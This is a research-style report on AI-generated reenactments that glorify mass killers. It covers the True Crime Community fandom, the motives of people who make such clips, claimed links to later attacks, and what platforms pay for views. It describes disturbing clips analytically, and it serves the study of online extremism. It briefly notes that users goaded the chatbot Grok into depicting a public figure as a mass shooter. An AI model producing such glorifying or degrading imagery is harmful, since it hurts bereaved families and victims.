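# AI-Generated Reenactments of Mass Violence: How the Pursuit of Attention Glorifies Killers

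## What a synthetic reenactment is and how it could cause harm

A synthetic reenactment is AI-generated video, image or audio that restages a real act of violence or depicts its real perpetrators or victims. Such clips became common on social media between 2023 and 2026, as video generators became cheap and easy to use. Some restage a shooting, some have a murdered person narrate their own death, and some place a killer in a comic or romantic scene. Many of the people who make or share them seem to want views, money, laughs or standing in a fan community, rather than to win converts to a cause.

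On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, six of them at the local secondary school. A TikTok user then posted a clip of the attacker dancing in front of the school, with an incorrect death toll to one side and an approving caption. Herberhold (2026), in *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, found the clip among the fan edits, memes and information posts that users of TikTok, X, Tumblr and Discord made about the attacker. The motive for the attack was still unclear when Herberhold wrote in May, so whoever made the clip was very unlikely to be promoting the attacker's cause.

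The clip came out of the True Crime Community (TCC), an online fandom devoted to mass killers, mostly non-violent, with a small violent fringe. The ADL, an American anti-extremism organisation, distinguishes this fandom from the far larger audience for true-crime podcasts and documentaries in *The True Crime Community (TCC)*. TCC members admire the killers, and most are minors or young adults. Fans were remaking attack material before AI tools were available. For *Global Online Subculture Surrounding School Shootings*, Raitanen and Oksanen (2018) interviewed 22 people with a deep interest in school shootings who were re-creating and circulating media content about the attacks. They sorted these people into researchers, "fan girls", devotees of the 1999 Columbine attack, and copycats.

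### How people make the clips

In text-to-video generation, a user types a description, and a model trained on a very large collection of captioned footage produces a clip to match. Most such models start from random noise and refine it step by step until the frames fit the description. In image-to-video generation, the user supplies a picture that sets the face, clothes and setting, and the model generates the frames that follow.

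A motion template is a recorded movement, often a dance. The software tracks how the recorded dancer's body moves and makes the person in a picture move the same way. The Tumbler Ridge clip came from Viggle AI, a free app of this type that launched in March 2024. *An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026) describes how the user uploads an image and either picks a ready-made dance or supplies a reference clip. Someone can therefore make a video of an attacker dancing without footage of the attacker or any skill in drawing or animation.

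Fans now need less source material, because a generator can do a good deal with one photograph. Hand-made fan edits depend on what an attack left behind. ADL attributes Columbine's near-mythical standing in the fandom partly to the quantity of home videos, writings, photographs and police reports, and the popularity of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack to its livestream, which gave fans footage to edit.

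### From fan edits to generators

Recreating an attack as a video game used to take real work. In 2005 an independent filmmaker in Colorado released a role-playing game that restages the Columbine attack. It took him about six months and 200 to 300 hours, using software that generated much of the code. The game was downloaded 10,000 times in its first year, and after the press noticed it, the total passed 400,000 by March 2007. That year an Australian amateur released a crude game about the Virginia Tech shooting less than a month after it happened.

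Roblox, a platform where users build and share their own games, later made such recreations even easier to produce. ADL has identified more than 40 games across various platforms that recreate real attacks. People have kept making game-based reenactments since AI video arrived. *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), documents TikTok videos in which players use a virtual-reality game to restage white supremacist killings.

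Material glorifying mass killers had a large audience before realistic generators existed. For *Minors exposed to mass shooter glorification across mainstream social media platforms* (2024), Ayad and Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, set up accounts posing as minors and collected 127 TikTok videos and 54 posts on X. They found that material glorifying five attackers had drawn over 1.7 million views in four months. The most popular item, with more than 399,000 views, showed the Columbine attackers on mock posters for a cartoon film. A Roblox recreation of the same attack was also among the top three.

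In 2023 and early 2024, TikTok accounts posted the first AI videos in the genre, clips in which murder victims appear to tell their own stories. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, found at least 16 uploads about one man killed in early 2024. One of them, posted three days after the killing, drew 5 million views. It seems to combine an AI-generated portrait, AI animation and an AI voice, which recounts the death in the first person over suspense music. The voice describes a knife, but officials said the man had been shot.

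Fans next made videos of attackers dancing. In research from November 2025 to April 2026, analysts at the intelligence firm Graphika saw them move on to realistic restagings, many made with OpenAI's video generator Sora (*Close to the Edge*). OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, but comparable tools were already on the market and have improved since. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced a model that produces 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references.

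Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November 2026, makes clips of up to 15 seconds. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% price cut, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), gives the new price as seven US cents per second at 720p, or about a dollar for 15 seconds. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that people without a subscription can try some of the features for free. Neither company's launch has anything to do with violent material, and Google puts an invisible watermark in every video. The prices matter here only because they show how little money it now takes to turn an idea into a finished clip. A playable game is a larger project than a 15-second video, so comparing a dollar with 200 hours exaggerates the saving, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

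### What counts as glorification

Glorification means presenting an attack or attacker as admirable, funny, attractive or worth copying. It is judged by what viewers see, whatever the maker intended. A news report on the Tumbler Ridge attack may show the same school and give the number of dead to inform viewers. A documentary tries to explain, a memorial focuses on the dead, and a work of art may restage a killing to make its audience think about it. All of these can use the same photographs and software as a fan edit.

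A synthetic reenactment need not glorify anyone. For example, a family might animate a photograph of their dead child for a memorial. The clips in which victims appear to talk are reenactments too, but most of the harm they do comes from exploiting the victim rather than flattering the killer. A killer can also be glorified without AI, as in a pencil drawing of a school shooter surrounded by hearts.

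Judging by effect leaves hard cases. The maker of the 2005 Columbine game had been bullied as a teenager and meant it to criticise how the media had sensationalised the shooting. One victim's father said that it trivialised the killers' actions. A survivor gave it guarded support but objected to what he saw as glamorisation. After a gunman attacked a Montreal college in 2006, newspapers reported that he had listed the game among those he played. The definition does not settle whether the game counts as glorification, but it does make the maker's good intentions irrelevant, along with any label the maker gives the work. Ayad and Frances-Wright found Roblox versions of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, that their makers described as "educational".

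Mockery can also glorify mass violence, because people who jeer at a killer for killing too few are treating deaths as a score. ADL describes group chats that belittle attacks with few deaths.

Glorification, in this wide definition, is a property of the clip, and a clip can glorify an attack even if its maker has no strong beliefs. Sharing one therefore doesn't show that a person supports murder. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that earlier studies of Columbine fans equated admiration for the attackers with approval of what they did. Smith (2026) gives a reason for more caution about motives, since many of the amateurs who combed through the online traces of the attacker who struck a school in Madison, Wisconsin, in December 2024 were trying to understand a senseless act, and only a few admired her. Symbols are also a poor guide to belief. ADL finds that fans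 praise white supremacist and Islamist attacks side by side and use the slogans of both mainly to show that they belong.

### Harm by intent and harm by incentive

Much of the material here better fits an account in which people respond to rewards and cause harm as a by-product. Some of it fits the usual account of AI misuse, which focuses on what the tool adds for a person who wants to do harm.

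One clip traced by Tell MAMA, a British organisation that records anti-Muslim hate, is an example of both. A TikTok account that appears to be in Brazil made footage of the Christchurch attack, in which 51 Muslims died, look like a popular video game. The account had done the same with other real killings. A neo-Nazi account in Britain then shared the clip on X five times, with the Brazilian account's watermark still on it, in posts that called for violence against Muslims and attacks on mosques. Tell MAMA did not establish the animator's motive, but because the other killings were unrelated, the animator seems more likely to have wanted viewers than to have been promoting a cause.

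Platforms supply the reward through engagement, the viewer actions they record, such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and following. Engagement farming is posting material only because it draws views that the poster can turn into money or followers. It works with any subject that makes people stop scrolling. EBU's *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement* reports that during the Texas floods of July 2025, an account posted AI footage imagining the plight of missing girls while people were still unaccounted for. Violence also draws views. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) found cheap AI cartoons that copy the look of terrorist propaganda but were not made by committed supporters.

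The distinction affects which measures would work. A platform that looks for extremists would probably miss the Brazilian animator. One that stopped paying for views of these reenactments might discourage the animator but would not deter the neo-Nazi, who was not motivated by money.

### Four links from a clip to a later attack

The most serious charge against synthetic reenactments is that they help to produce further attacks. That charge depends on a chain of four links:

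1. Attention rewards making the clip.
2. Ranking spreads it.
3. Its spread confers notoriety on the attacker.
4. Notoriety influences a few vulnerable people.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one only weakly supports the next. For example, showing that attention drives production requires evidence of what makers earn, what they say they want, and whether they make more clips when one does well. A high view count doesn't establish any of this, since a fan might have made the same clip for a few friends.

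View counts also can't be used to tell how the clip spread. On most large platforms, people watch an engagement-ranked feed, which is ordered by a model's predictions of how much each viewer will engage with each item. Amplification is the extra reach an item gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed. The 1.7 million views that Ayad and Frances-Wright counted could have come through ranking, search or the makers' own followers. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community*, published in November 2026, argues that the fandom was largely isolated on Tumblr and that TikTok's algorithm now puts its videos in front of a much larger audience. That mechanism is plausible, but measuring the size of its effect requires a comparison with a baseline.

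Clips of an attacker may spread because the attacker is already notorious, rather than cause the notoriety. Fans choose attackers who are already famous, and Columbine had more than two decades of press coverage before anyone could animate a photograph. A clip adds notoriety only if it reaches people who did not know of the attacker, or makes the attacker more attractive to people who did. Some clips do seem to reach new people. Lucini saw TikTok commenters asking for details of the attack behind a dancing clip. News coverage raised the same problem before these clips did, and no-notoriety guidelines advise newsrooms to report attacks without giving prominence to the attacker's name, face or writings.

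Influence on later attackers is the hardest link to establish, and the term covers both copycat attacks and contagion. In a copycat attack, the perpetrator knowingly models the attack on a particular earlier one. Investigators find the evidence in diaries, clothing and posts. Five weeks after the Madison shooting, a 17-year-old opened fire at a high school in Nashville, Tennessee, and according to ADL his online diary named the Madison attacker as his inspiration. Contagion is a rise in the rate of similar acts across a population after one act, and it can be detected only from the number and dates of those acts. Either can occur without the other. Someone who was going to attack anyway may wear the same kind of shirt as an earlier killer without changing the rate, and the rate may rise even if no attacker mentions an earlier one.

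Attacks are so rare that the influence of clips is hard to detect even if it is real. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's worth of clips moved one viewer in ten million to violence. A hundred million viewers would then include ten attackers, and no survey or laboratory study of ordinary size would detect the effect. Raw totals don't settle the question either. ISD links 33 successful or disrupted US attacks to the fandom since the start of 2024, more than double the 15 it had counted by October 2025, and points out that the surge coincides with the move to TikTok. But the two may have a common cause, and the count could have risen just because police and researchers have become more alert to the fandom. Totals also depend on what counts as "linked". ADL left the May 2026 attack on a San Diego mosque out of its figures because the attackers, though familiar with the fandom's culture,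 did not identify as members.

A reenactment can harm bereaved families simply by spreading far enough to reach them. The father of a 14-year-old boy killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, has written for Safe Schools for Alex about learning that his son's killer has fans, which hurts even if nobody commits another attack.

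## Documented cases and the people who make them

Most of the evidence on who makes synthetic reenactments, and whether they do it for attention, comes from analysts who monitor violent online communities, save the clips they find and read the captions and comments. Graphika, Media Matters and an Italian research group called ITSTIME (Italian Team for Security, Terroristic Issues and Managing Emergencies) did much of this work. Their analysts did not interview the makers, so they had to infer motives from what people posted.

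### Killers as performers, friends and lovers

Graphika's analysts found the widest range of clips. For six months they followed the violent fringe of the TCC and a looser set of communities that post deliberately offensive material and pass it off as irony. Most of the clips were on TikTok and X, with a few on Instagram, Pinterest, Tumblr and YouTube.

Many of the clips celebrate an attack outright. In one, the Christchurch attacker plays a DJ set outside a mosque while fireworks form the number 51, the number of people he killed. Several others show the men who attacked schools in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012 and Uvalde, Texas, in 2022 surrounded by smiling children. In some restaged attacks, the victims laugh and play along with the attacker, and in some, a voice track excuses the killing. Accounts that glorify Islamic State shared clips in the same style about the 2019 bombings in Sri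 Lanka and the 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow.

Other clips make killers likeable by showing them putting on make-up, playing with animals or falling in love with one another. Fans say these videos help them feel closer to the killers and make the killers "real". Graphika points out that some of these fans were small children, or not yet born, when the attacks took place. The romance clips regularly drew thousands of views and likes.

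Makers also mock victims. One series turns a Japanese schoolgirl whose abusers murdered her in the late 1980s into a character in a romantic comedy, and other clips have her say that she deserved what happened to her. Makers also mock attackers who killed nobody or whom the police arrested in time. Graphika's analysts regularly saw comments under those clips that admired the attacker, so even a mocking clip can bring an attacker fans.

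### One dance, three communities

In February 2026, Lucini and two colleagues at ITSTIME published their findings on Viggle AI, the app used to make the Tumbler Ridge clip. They were monitoring the extreme right, the TCC, and supporters of jihadist organisations such as Islamic State. People in all three groups used the app to make the same kind of video, in which an attacker dances at the scene of the attack with the death toll on screen.

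The groups chose different attackers. Far-right accounts favoured the Christchurch attacker and usually put a symbol of Islam beside the number 51, for the 51 Muslims he killed. Fans in the TCC mostly chose school shooters, but also some serial killers. Supporters of jihadist groups chose the perpetrators of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting and, most recently, the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Some inserted a well-known Islamic State militant into an official propaganda film and left the logo of the group's media arm visible.

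People also publish on Viggle itself, which has a feed, a search bar and profile pages that show likes and followers. The team found whole accounts there about individual attackers. Some users posted their dancing figures against a plain green background, which lets other people add them to their own videos. Viggle had more than 40 million users by then, but Lucini and colleagues give no count of the clips, so the share of users involved can't be calculated.

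### Atrocities as comedy

Google released its video generator Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Six weeks later Richards (2025), in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*, described TikTok videos that people had apparently made with it. In one, which had a million views, a man narrates his day in a Nazi concentration camp like a cheerful travel vlogger, beside a crematorium chimney and a pile of shoes. In another, Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of American folklore, wears Ku Klux Klan robes and rides a horse as he chases a Black man.

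The camp video restages a real atrocity, so it counts as a synthetic reenactment even though the narrator is invented. The Klan clip fits less clearly because it evokes a kind of crime rather than a specific one. Most of the videos in the set were racist caricatures not based on real events, including the most popular, with 14.2 million views, in which a police officer spots a Black person and opens fire.

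ITSTIME's other study, from August 2026, covers videos further removed from real events. In it, Pugnana and two colleagues describe a violent offshoot of the AI fruit and vegetable cartoons that had spread on TikTok. A carrot kills a potato with a saw in one clip and with a hammer in another, and commenters joked that the AI had learned from drug cartels. One video copies the opening of an Islamic State propaganda film before a potato explodes. In another, a carrot caliph promises his army that their state will rise again. One account named a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation in its profile, and commenters on its videos cited death tolls from real attacks.

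Most of these cartoons fall outside the definition of a synthetic reenactment because they show vegetables rather than real perpetrators or victims. But since few people become fans of a vegetable, the cartoons make it easier to see what besides fandom might lead people to make violent clips.

### What hand-picked samples can establish

None of the three organisations drew a random sample. Their analysts looked where they expected to find such clips and reported the ones that struck them. The samples prove that the clips exist, but they cannot show how common the clips are or what share of fans make them. Graphika does not say how many clips its analysts saved, and even a count would not show whether they had found most of the reenactments on TikTok or a tiny fraction of them.

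The analysts' search methods also shaped the kind of maker they found. Lucini and colleagues began from communities they already regarded as extremist, so every clip they collected appeared alongside extremist material. Graphika's analysts began from communities that glorify violence, and would seldom have come across someone who animates murder victims purely for views. Richards identified videos partly by captions, hashtags and usernames that mention AI, which favours people showing off a new tool. Each team might have reported a different mix of motives if it had started elsewhere.

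View counts are incomplete too. Richards gives them for most videos, Graphika reports only "thousands" for the romantic clips, and Lucini and colleagues give none. Researchers are also much more likely to come across a clip with millions of views than one with 40, so the typical reenactment probably reaches far fewer people than the examples in these studies.

The findings agree with one another. ADL independently found the dancing clips and the videos of school shooters putting on make-up. GPAHE's *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom* (2026) lists AI videos of killers among the material that fans brought to TikTok as they moved from Tumblr. Because several teams found the same genre within months, it is unlikely to be the work of a handful of people.

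People who work with harmful content expect more of it. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, ran six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in fields such as child safety and violent extremism. The specialists thought that generative AI lets more people make harmful material, and make it faster. This is informed opinion, not based on measurement. Four of the five researchers work for Google, which makes Veo, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

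### Who belongs to the fandom

Graphika describes the TCC with a four-tier model that other researchers drew up:

- Mainstream consumers follow and discuss violent crimes and seldom do anything extremist.
- Admirers identify with the attackers. Their attachment is parasocial, meaning one-sided, as with a celebrity who doesn't know the fan exists.
- Violent clusters overlap heavily with extremist spaces.
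- An extremely small number of people go on to commit violence.

Graphika places the fans in its study between the admirers and the violent clusters. If that is right, the typical maker has gone well past an interest in true crime but is not planning an attack. The model does not estimate how many people move from one tier to the next or drift away, so it should not be read as showing that fans inevitably progress toward violence.

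Many fans oppose further violence. ISD's *Memetic violence* (2025) describes participants who beg others not to attack anyone, some on moral grounds and some because they fear that platforms will ban the whole fandom. But *Memetic violence* also argues that the fandom can encourage violence whatever its average member wants, because it guarantees an attacker an audience that will study every detail of the attack.

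Researchers also disagree about who counts as a member of the true crime community (TCC). ADL excludes the ordinary true-crime audience. *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026), from PERIL, an American laboratory that studies polarisation and extremism, includes podcasts and documentaries and treats the admirers of killers as a fringe. A statement such as "most of the TCC is non-violent" is therefore almost trivially true under PERIL's definition and more informative under ADL's.

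### Makers who want money

Money is the simplest motive to understand but has the least direct evidence. None of these investigators traced a payment to anyone who made a reenactment, so the case for this motive rests on how certain accounts behave.

Media Matters documented clips narrated by animated murder victims. A desire for views best explains these clips, because animating a victim earns an account little standing among fans who admire killers.

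Pugnana and colleagues classify the vegetable cartoons as "AI slop", cheap material that people mass-produce for clicks and advertising revenue. One person can generate hundreds of short videos and needs only a few to do well. Slop in general makes money this way, but the team had no earnings figures for the accounts that posted violent cartoons, and some may have earned nothing.

A related genre supports the same reading by analogy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, reported that TikTok users were altering real footage of arrests so that police officers appeared to kiss and grope the women in custody. Making such videos requires no ideological motive, and the case shows that people will degrade real strangers on video when the result gets engagement. It doesn't show that the same people or rewards are behind clips of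 mass killers, which draw a different audience and which platforms have different reasons to remove.

### Makers who want standing

There is better evidence that fans make clips to win other fans' approval, because some of the exchange happens in public. Lucini and colleagues saw commenters ask for a dancing video of a particular murderer, and concluded that makers produced some clips on request. Someone building a large account to make money would also take requests, but the fandom's audiences look small for that. The romantic clips drew thousands of views, while the concentration camp video drew a million.

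The Riedman Report's *Algorithmic extremism with AI-powered radicalization tools*, by a researcher who studies school shootings, says that creating and posting fan art of school shooters is how young people earn respect and acceptance in the TCC. This is one observer's judgement, and he offers no interviews to support it. But it fits what ADL saw in group chats and comment sections, where members shame harmless posts and reward obscure knowledge and spectacle. It would also explain why the clips are so exact about places and numbers, since details such as an accurate school building show other fans that the maker did the research. ADL also describes small teams that call themselves studios, build games that recreate attacks, and advertise them on X and TikTok.

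Status can also depend on more than clips, as when commenters offer someone admiration for carrying out an attack. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, reports that the 16-year-old who attacked a school in Evergreen, Colorado, in 2025 had posted a photograph of an earlier attacker on TikTok, and that commenters encouraged him to be a "hero".

Some attackers make this material themselves. ADL has seen perpetrators make animations, edits or AI videos of themselves before their attacks, apparently so that fans would glorify them afterwards. The man who shot people at the Teotihuacán ruins in Mexico in April 2026 had used AI to make a picture of himself posing with the Columbine attackers, and was carrying it at the time.

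### Jokes, shock and belief

Some makers seem to want a laugh or a horrified reaction. The clearest evidence is a Graphika footnote about clips that promote a network notorious for blackmailing children. Neither the people who made the clips nor the network's members considered the makers part of the network, which the makers treated as a silly meme. Graphika also found users who claim to mock the TCC while taking part in it. Others, who don't appear to be serving any cause, goaded the chatbot Grok into making pictures of Elon Musk, who controls the company behind it, as the Buffalo attacker.

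A joke may still reflect what its maker believes, however. People with racist views may find racist jokes funny, and they can say "it was only a joke" when anyone objects. The concentration camp video could come from a committed antisemite or from a bored teenager testing how far the generator would go. Some comments under other videos in Richards's collection read as sincere racism, but they are evidence about the viewers rather than the people who made the videos.

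Some makers also promote a cause, and their choice of details looks deliberate. Supporters of jihadist groups in ITSTIME's study used the names and numbers of their own side's attacks, and some kept an official logo on screen. The accounts that put a symbol of Islam next to the Christchurch death toll were advertising the victims' religion, which a fan with no interest in politics could easily leave out. The virtual-reality restagings that GPAHE documented copy neo-Nazi symbols, and some simulate attacks on LGBTQ+ people.

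Even so, symbols can mislead about what a video's maker believes. Graphika found videos based on a myth, popular with Nazi occultists, about a hidden Aryan kingdom inside the Earth. In them, characters who are turned away for not being white return with blond hair and blue eyes and are let in. The makers cast the murdered Japanese schoolgirl in this role, as well as the 2025 Nashville attacker, who was Black. A sincere white supremacist would have little reason to let either of them into the kingdom, so the makers may find the mythology absurd, even as they spread it to viewers who don't know it is a joke.

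The attacks an account restages over time are a better clue to its maker's motive than any one symbol. An account that restages only white supremacist killings fits someone who shares the ideology, while one that moves between Columbine, Christchurch and the Orlando nightclub, whose attackers shared no political cause, fits a fan or someone seeking views.

### Why one clip fits every motive

People could make a video of the Christchurch attacker dancing in front of a mosque beside the number 51 for different reasons. A neo-Nazi might want to honour him, a fan to show other fans a favourite killer, a troll to upset people, and the owner of a content account to repeat the recent success of other dancing-killer videos. All four would upload a photograph to the same app, pick the same dance and add the same number. The results would look alike and show little of the maker's personality, because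 the software supplies most of what the viewer sees.

Analysts can look at the account that posted a clip, but those clues are unreliable too. Pugnana and colleagues found vegetable cartoons posted with hashtags that Islamic State supporters use, yet concluded that committed supporters had not made them. They may well be right, since anyone can use a group's hashtags to reach its audience. But they do not explain how they ruled supporters out, and a supporter who made the cartoons as a joke would leave the same traces.

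The account that posts a clip may not belong to the person who made it. Fans download and repost one another's work, as the neo-Nazi account in Britain did with the Brazilian animator's footage. One person may also have several of the four motives. A 15-year-old might upload a clip because they admire the attacker, enjoy shocking classmates and hope to gain followers, and might not be able to pick one main reason.

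Payment records and interviews would help to separate the motives, as would posting histories that show what an account does when one subject stops drawing viewers. Raitanen and Oksanen's interviews, conducted before these tools existed, show that people in this subculture will talk to researchers. Platforms hold the payment records and the full posting histories.

### Why analysts still call it extremist

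ITSTIME's analysts found little ideology in much of what they collected. Lucini and colleagues write that people can produce this "ode to pure violence" without being affiliated with the causes involved, and that the TCC often shares no ideology. Their article is nevertheless titled "Extremist Exploitation of Viggle AI" and describes the clips as a new frontier in "spontaneous extremist propaganda". Graphika describes communities that venerate perpetrators of mass violence, but its analysts also say these communities don't actively promote a particular ideological agenda.

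This is partly because these words, like "glorification", describe what a clip does, whatever its maker meant. ITSTIME's analysts also point out that the comments can supply the ideological background a clip leaves out.

The word "extremist" has also become broader. Kelley and colleagues use a traditional definition, under which violent extremism glorifies, encourages or facilitates violence in support of ideological goals. Researchers and the FBI now also speak of nihilistic violent extremism, which covers people who want violence or notoriety and act out of hatred for humanity, without a single unifying ideology. A joke about Columbine may be extremist under the newer definition but not under the traditional one. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether the people who make this content are attention seekers or extremists comes from writers using different definitions.

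The broad label is useful because platforms already have rules and staff for extremism, so a report that uses the word is more likely to get a response. But the word also implies that a person has an ideological cause, and investigators who look for one will miss the people who have none. ISD's analysts consider ideological markers unreliable and advise platforms to rely less on them and to look for behaviour that suggests someone is preparing for violence.

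### Attacks that researchers link to the fandom

The strongest reason to take the fandom seriously is the number of attackers who took an interest in it. On 6 April 2026, ISD's analysts raised their count since the start of 2024 from 15 cases to at least 25, made up of nine attacks and 16 disrupted plots. They added three older plots that they had since found, one attack and two plots from late 2025, and four plots from the first months of 2026, when they knew of no new attacks.

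"Linked" is a fairly modest claim here. In nearly all the cases, ISD's analysts found that the suspect had shared or created online material about earlier mass attackers before the attack or arrest. In several, they also found the suspect's accounts in the fandom's spaces. For one plot in California in May 2025, they could not see the posts and relied on statements by police and the press.

The word does not mean that the fandom ordered or caused the attack, that the attacker considered themselves a member, or that they had ever seen a synthetic reenactment. Someone who has already decided to attack a school has an obvious reason to read about earlier attackers, so an interest in Columbine may be either a result or a cause of that decision. To find out how often each happens, researchers would need to compare the attackers with similar young people who shared the same material and never hurt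 anyone.

Other organisations apply different rules and get different totals.

| Count | Period | Attacks | Failed or disrupted plots | What links a case to the TCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, April 2026 update | January 2024 to April 2026 | 9 | 16 | Posts about earlier mass attackers, or accounts in TCC spaces |
| ADL, worldwide | 2024 to 2026 | 23 | 21 | Activity in TCC spaces, or praise for earlier attackers |
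| ADL, US cases only | 2024 to 2026 | 10 | 15 | As above |
| PERIL | May 2014 to August 2026 | 16 | 19 | A documented tie to the TCC or its fringe |

ADL's American cases add up to 25, the same total as ISD's. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both organisations depend on much the same court papers, news reports and social media accounts. ADL also seems to apply its rule inconsistently. It includes a 15-year-old, who attacked a school near Moscow in December 2025, for reportedly glorifying earlier attacks, but leaves out the San Diego mosque attackers because they did not identify as members.

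PERIL's data bear most directly on motive. Its 47 cases with a tie to the TCC include threats and child exploitation as well as attacks. In 25 of them, nobody involved had a known group affiliation. The next largest category, with 11 cases, was the incel movement, whose followers blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. These figures support ISD's judgement that attackers from the fandom rarely act for an ideology. But an attacker without a group may still hold extreme beliefs, and nearly half of the cases involved some affiliation.

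All these totals depend on how hard people look. In the week after the August 2025 attack on a school in Minneapolis, ISD's analysts gave police information about six people who appeared to be planning violence. Monitoring like this probably saves lives, and it also raises the number of disrupted plots. In September 2026, PERIL had 55 cases of nihilistic violence that targeted schools on record. By November, its *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* reported 146. PERIL must have added older cases or widened its search, because it recorded only 69 plots and attacks of every kind in 2026 up to mid-November.

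ISD's *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, published on 3 December 2026, provides the most recent figures. It reports at least 22 attacks linked to the community in 15 countries outside the United States between August and October, compared with three in the same months of 2025. Analysts have to search an attacker's accounts, often in another language, before they can establish a link, so better monitoring may explain part of that rise, though it would have to have improved a great deal to explain all of it.

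The same analysts see no apparent increase in linked violence in the United States, where the fandom began. Three weeks earlier, ISD had reported a surge there and put the American total at 33. Both statements can be true if most of the American growth was in disrupted plots or came earlier in the year.

None of these totals shows how many of the attackers had watched or made AI clips. ADL's examples prove that a few did.

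### How far attention explains the makers

"Attention" can be defined so broadly that it explains everyone who makes these reenactments. Fans want likes, trolls want outrage, and propagandists want people to notice their cause. An explanation that no maker could contradict isn't worth much, so it helps to ask whether a particular person would stop if nobody watched.

The people who animated murder victims in 2024 would almost certainly stop if strangers stopped watching, and so would most producers of violent vegetable cartoons. The pursuit of attention explains their work well without extremist intent. It also explains fans who make clips to impress other fans, though their audience can be tiny. Attention from a group chat of 20 people who recognise the school in the background may be enough to keep such a fan making clips, even if no strangers watch.

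The pursuit of attention is a poor explanation for fans who are attached to a killer. Those who say the clips make an attacker feel real are describing affection, or something close to it, which a person can enjoy alone. People drew school shooters in notebooks long before they could post the drawings online. Some of today's makers would probably keep generating videos for themselves without an audience, and researchers who collect only public posts would miss those videos.

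The pursuit of attention does not explain the makers who believe in the attackers' cause. Two of the three communities in ITSTIME's study, the extreme right and supporters of jihadist groups, were celebrating attacks on people they regard as enemies. Many of them would keep making reenactments with no audience beyond their own side. Their share of all makers is unknown because every sample that includes them began with a search for extremists.

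The attention account also covers only why people make these clips, not how others use them. A neo-Nazi can use a video someone made as a joke as propaganda, and a teenager who has never heard of the cause can share a neo-Nazi's video because the dance is funny.

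## What makers of synthetic reenactments earn

Nobody has published payment records for a person who restages shootings with AI, so the direct evidence of profit comes from related shock content, such as invented Holocaust victims and soldiers firing on migrant boats. The payment terms that platforms publish allow an estimate of what a synthetic reenactment could earn and explain why many would earn nothing.

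### Payment for views

TikTok (2024) announced its current payment scheme, the Creator Rewards Program, in March 2024. The program pays members for every thousand "qualified" views. According to Toptal, a marketplace for freelance workers, members must be at least 18, live in an eligible country, and have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Their videos must be original and more than a minute long. Toptal puts the usual rate in 2026 at 40 cents to a dollar per thousand views.

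TikTok does not pay for views of under five seconds or views outside the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that opens with the app, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*. In deciding what to pay, TikTok also considers a video's originality, how much of it people watch, how many users search for similar content, and its likes, comments and shares, according to the Daily Dot. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* describes creators' complaints in early 2026 that their payouts had fallen sharply, so the lower end of Toptal's range is the safer assumption.

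These terms exclude much of what the True Crime Community makes. Its members under 18 cannot join the scheme. Current generators produce clips well under a minute long, so a maker has to join several to reach the required length. The romantic clips of killers that Graphika found drew thousands of views. At 40 cents per thousand, 5,000 views would earn $2, even if TikTok counted all of them.

Realistic reenactments may also break TikTok's content rules, which members of the scheme must follow. TikTok bans realistic AI depictions of people under 18, which would rule out a restaged school shooting that shows pupils. It also bans AI depictions of private adults without their permission and misleading AI footage of a crisis. Storrito, which sells an Instagram scheduling tool, states that fully AI-generated videos cannot earn anything from the scheme, but this is weak evidence because Storrito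 is describing another company's terms.

Rules prevent payment only if TikTok notices that someone has broken them. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that use generative tools to automate much of their posting. One account posted fake news broadcasts, which TikTok bans. By mid-September 2025 its 1,333 videos had drawn 85 million views, and the account stayed online for another month.

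YouTube pays creators a share of revenue instead of a fixed rate. They get 55% of the subscription revenue it allocates to long videos and 45% of what it allocates to Shorts, its short-video format (YouTube, 2026). Under terms that take effect on 1 February 2027, creators will receive ad and subscription revenue from Shorts only if they had 10 million qualified Shorts views in the previous 90 days. New applicants will need 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. An account whose only success is a Shorts reenactment with 5 million views would therefore earn no ad revenue from it. YouTube also does not pay for repetitive or mass-produced videos, a category it renamed "inauthentic content" in July 2025.

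Meta runs an invitation-only scheme that pays Facebook users for posts that perform well. In August 2025 the BBC traced many AI images of Holocaust victims to a network of people in Pakistan working together to make money on Facebook. In screenshots it posted, one account claimed to have earned $20,000 from several schemes, including Meta's. Another of its posts appeared to show 1.2 billion views in four months. The BBC could not verify anyone's earnings. If both figures are true and cover the same period, the account earned less than two cents per thousand views, a small fraction of TikTok's rate.

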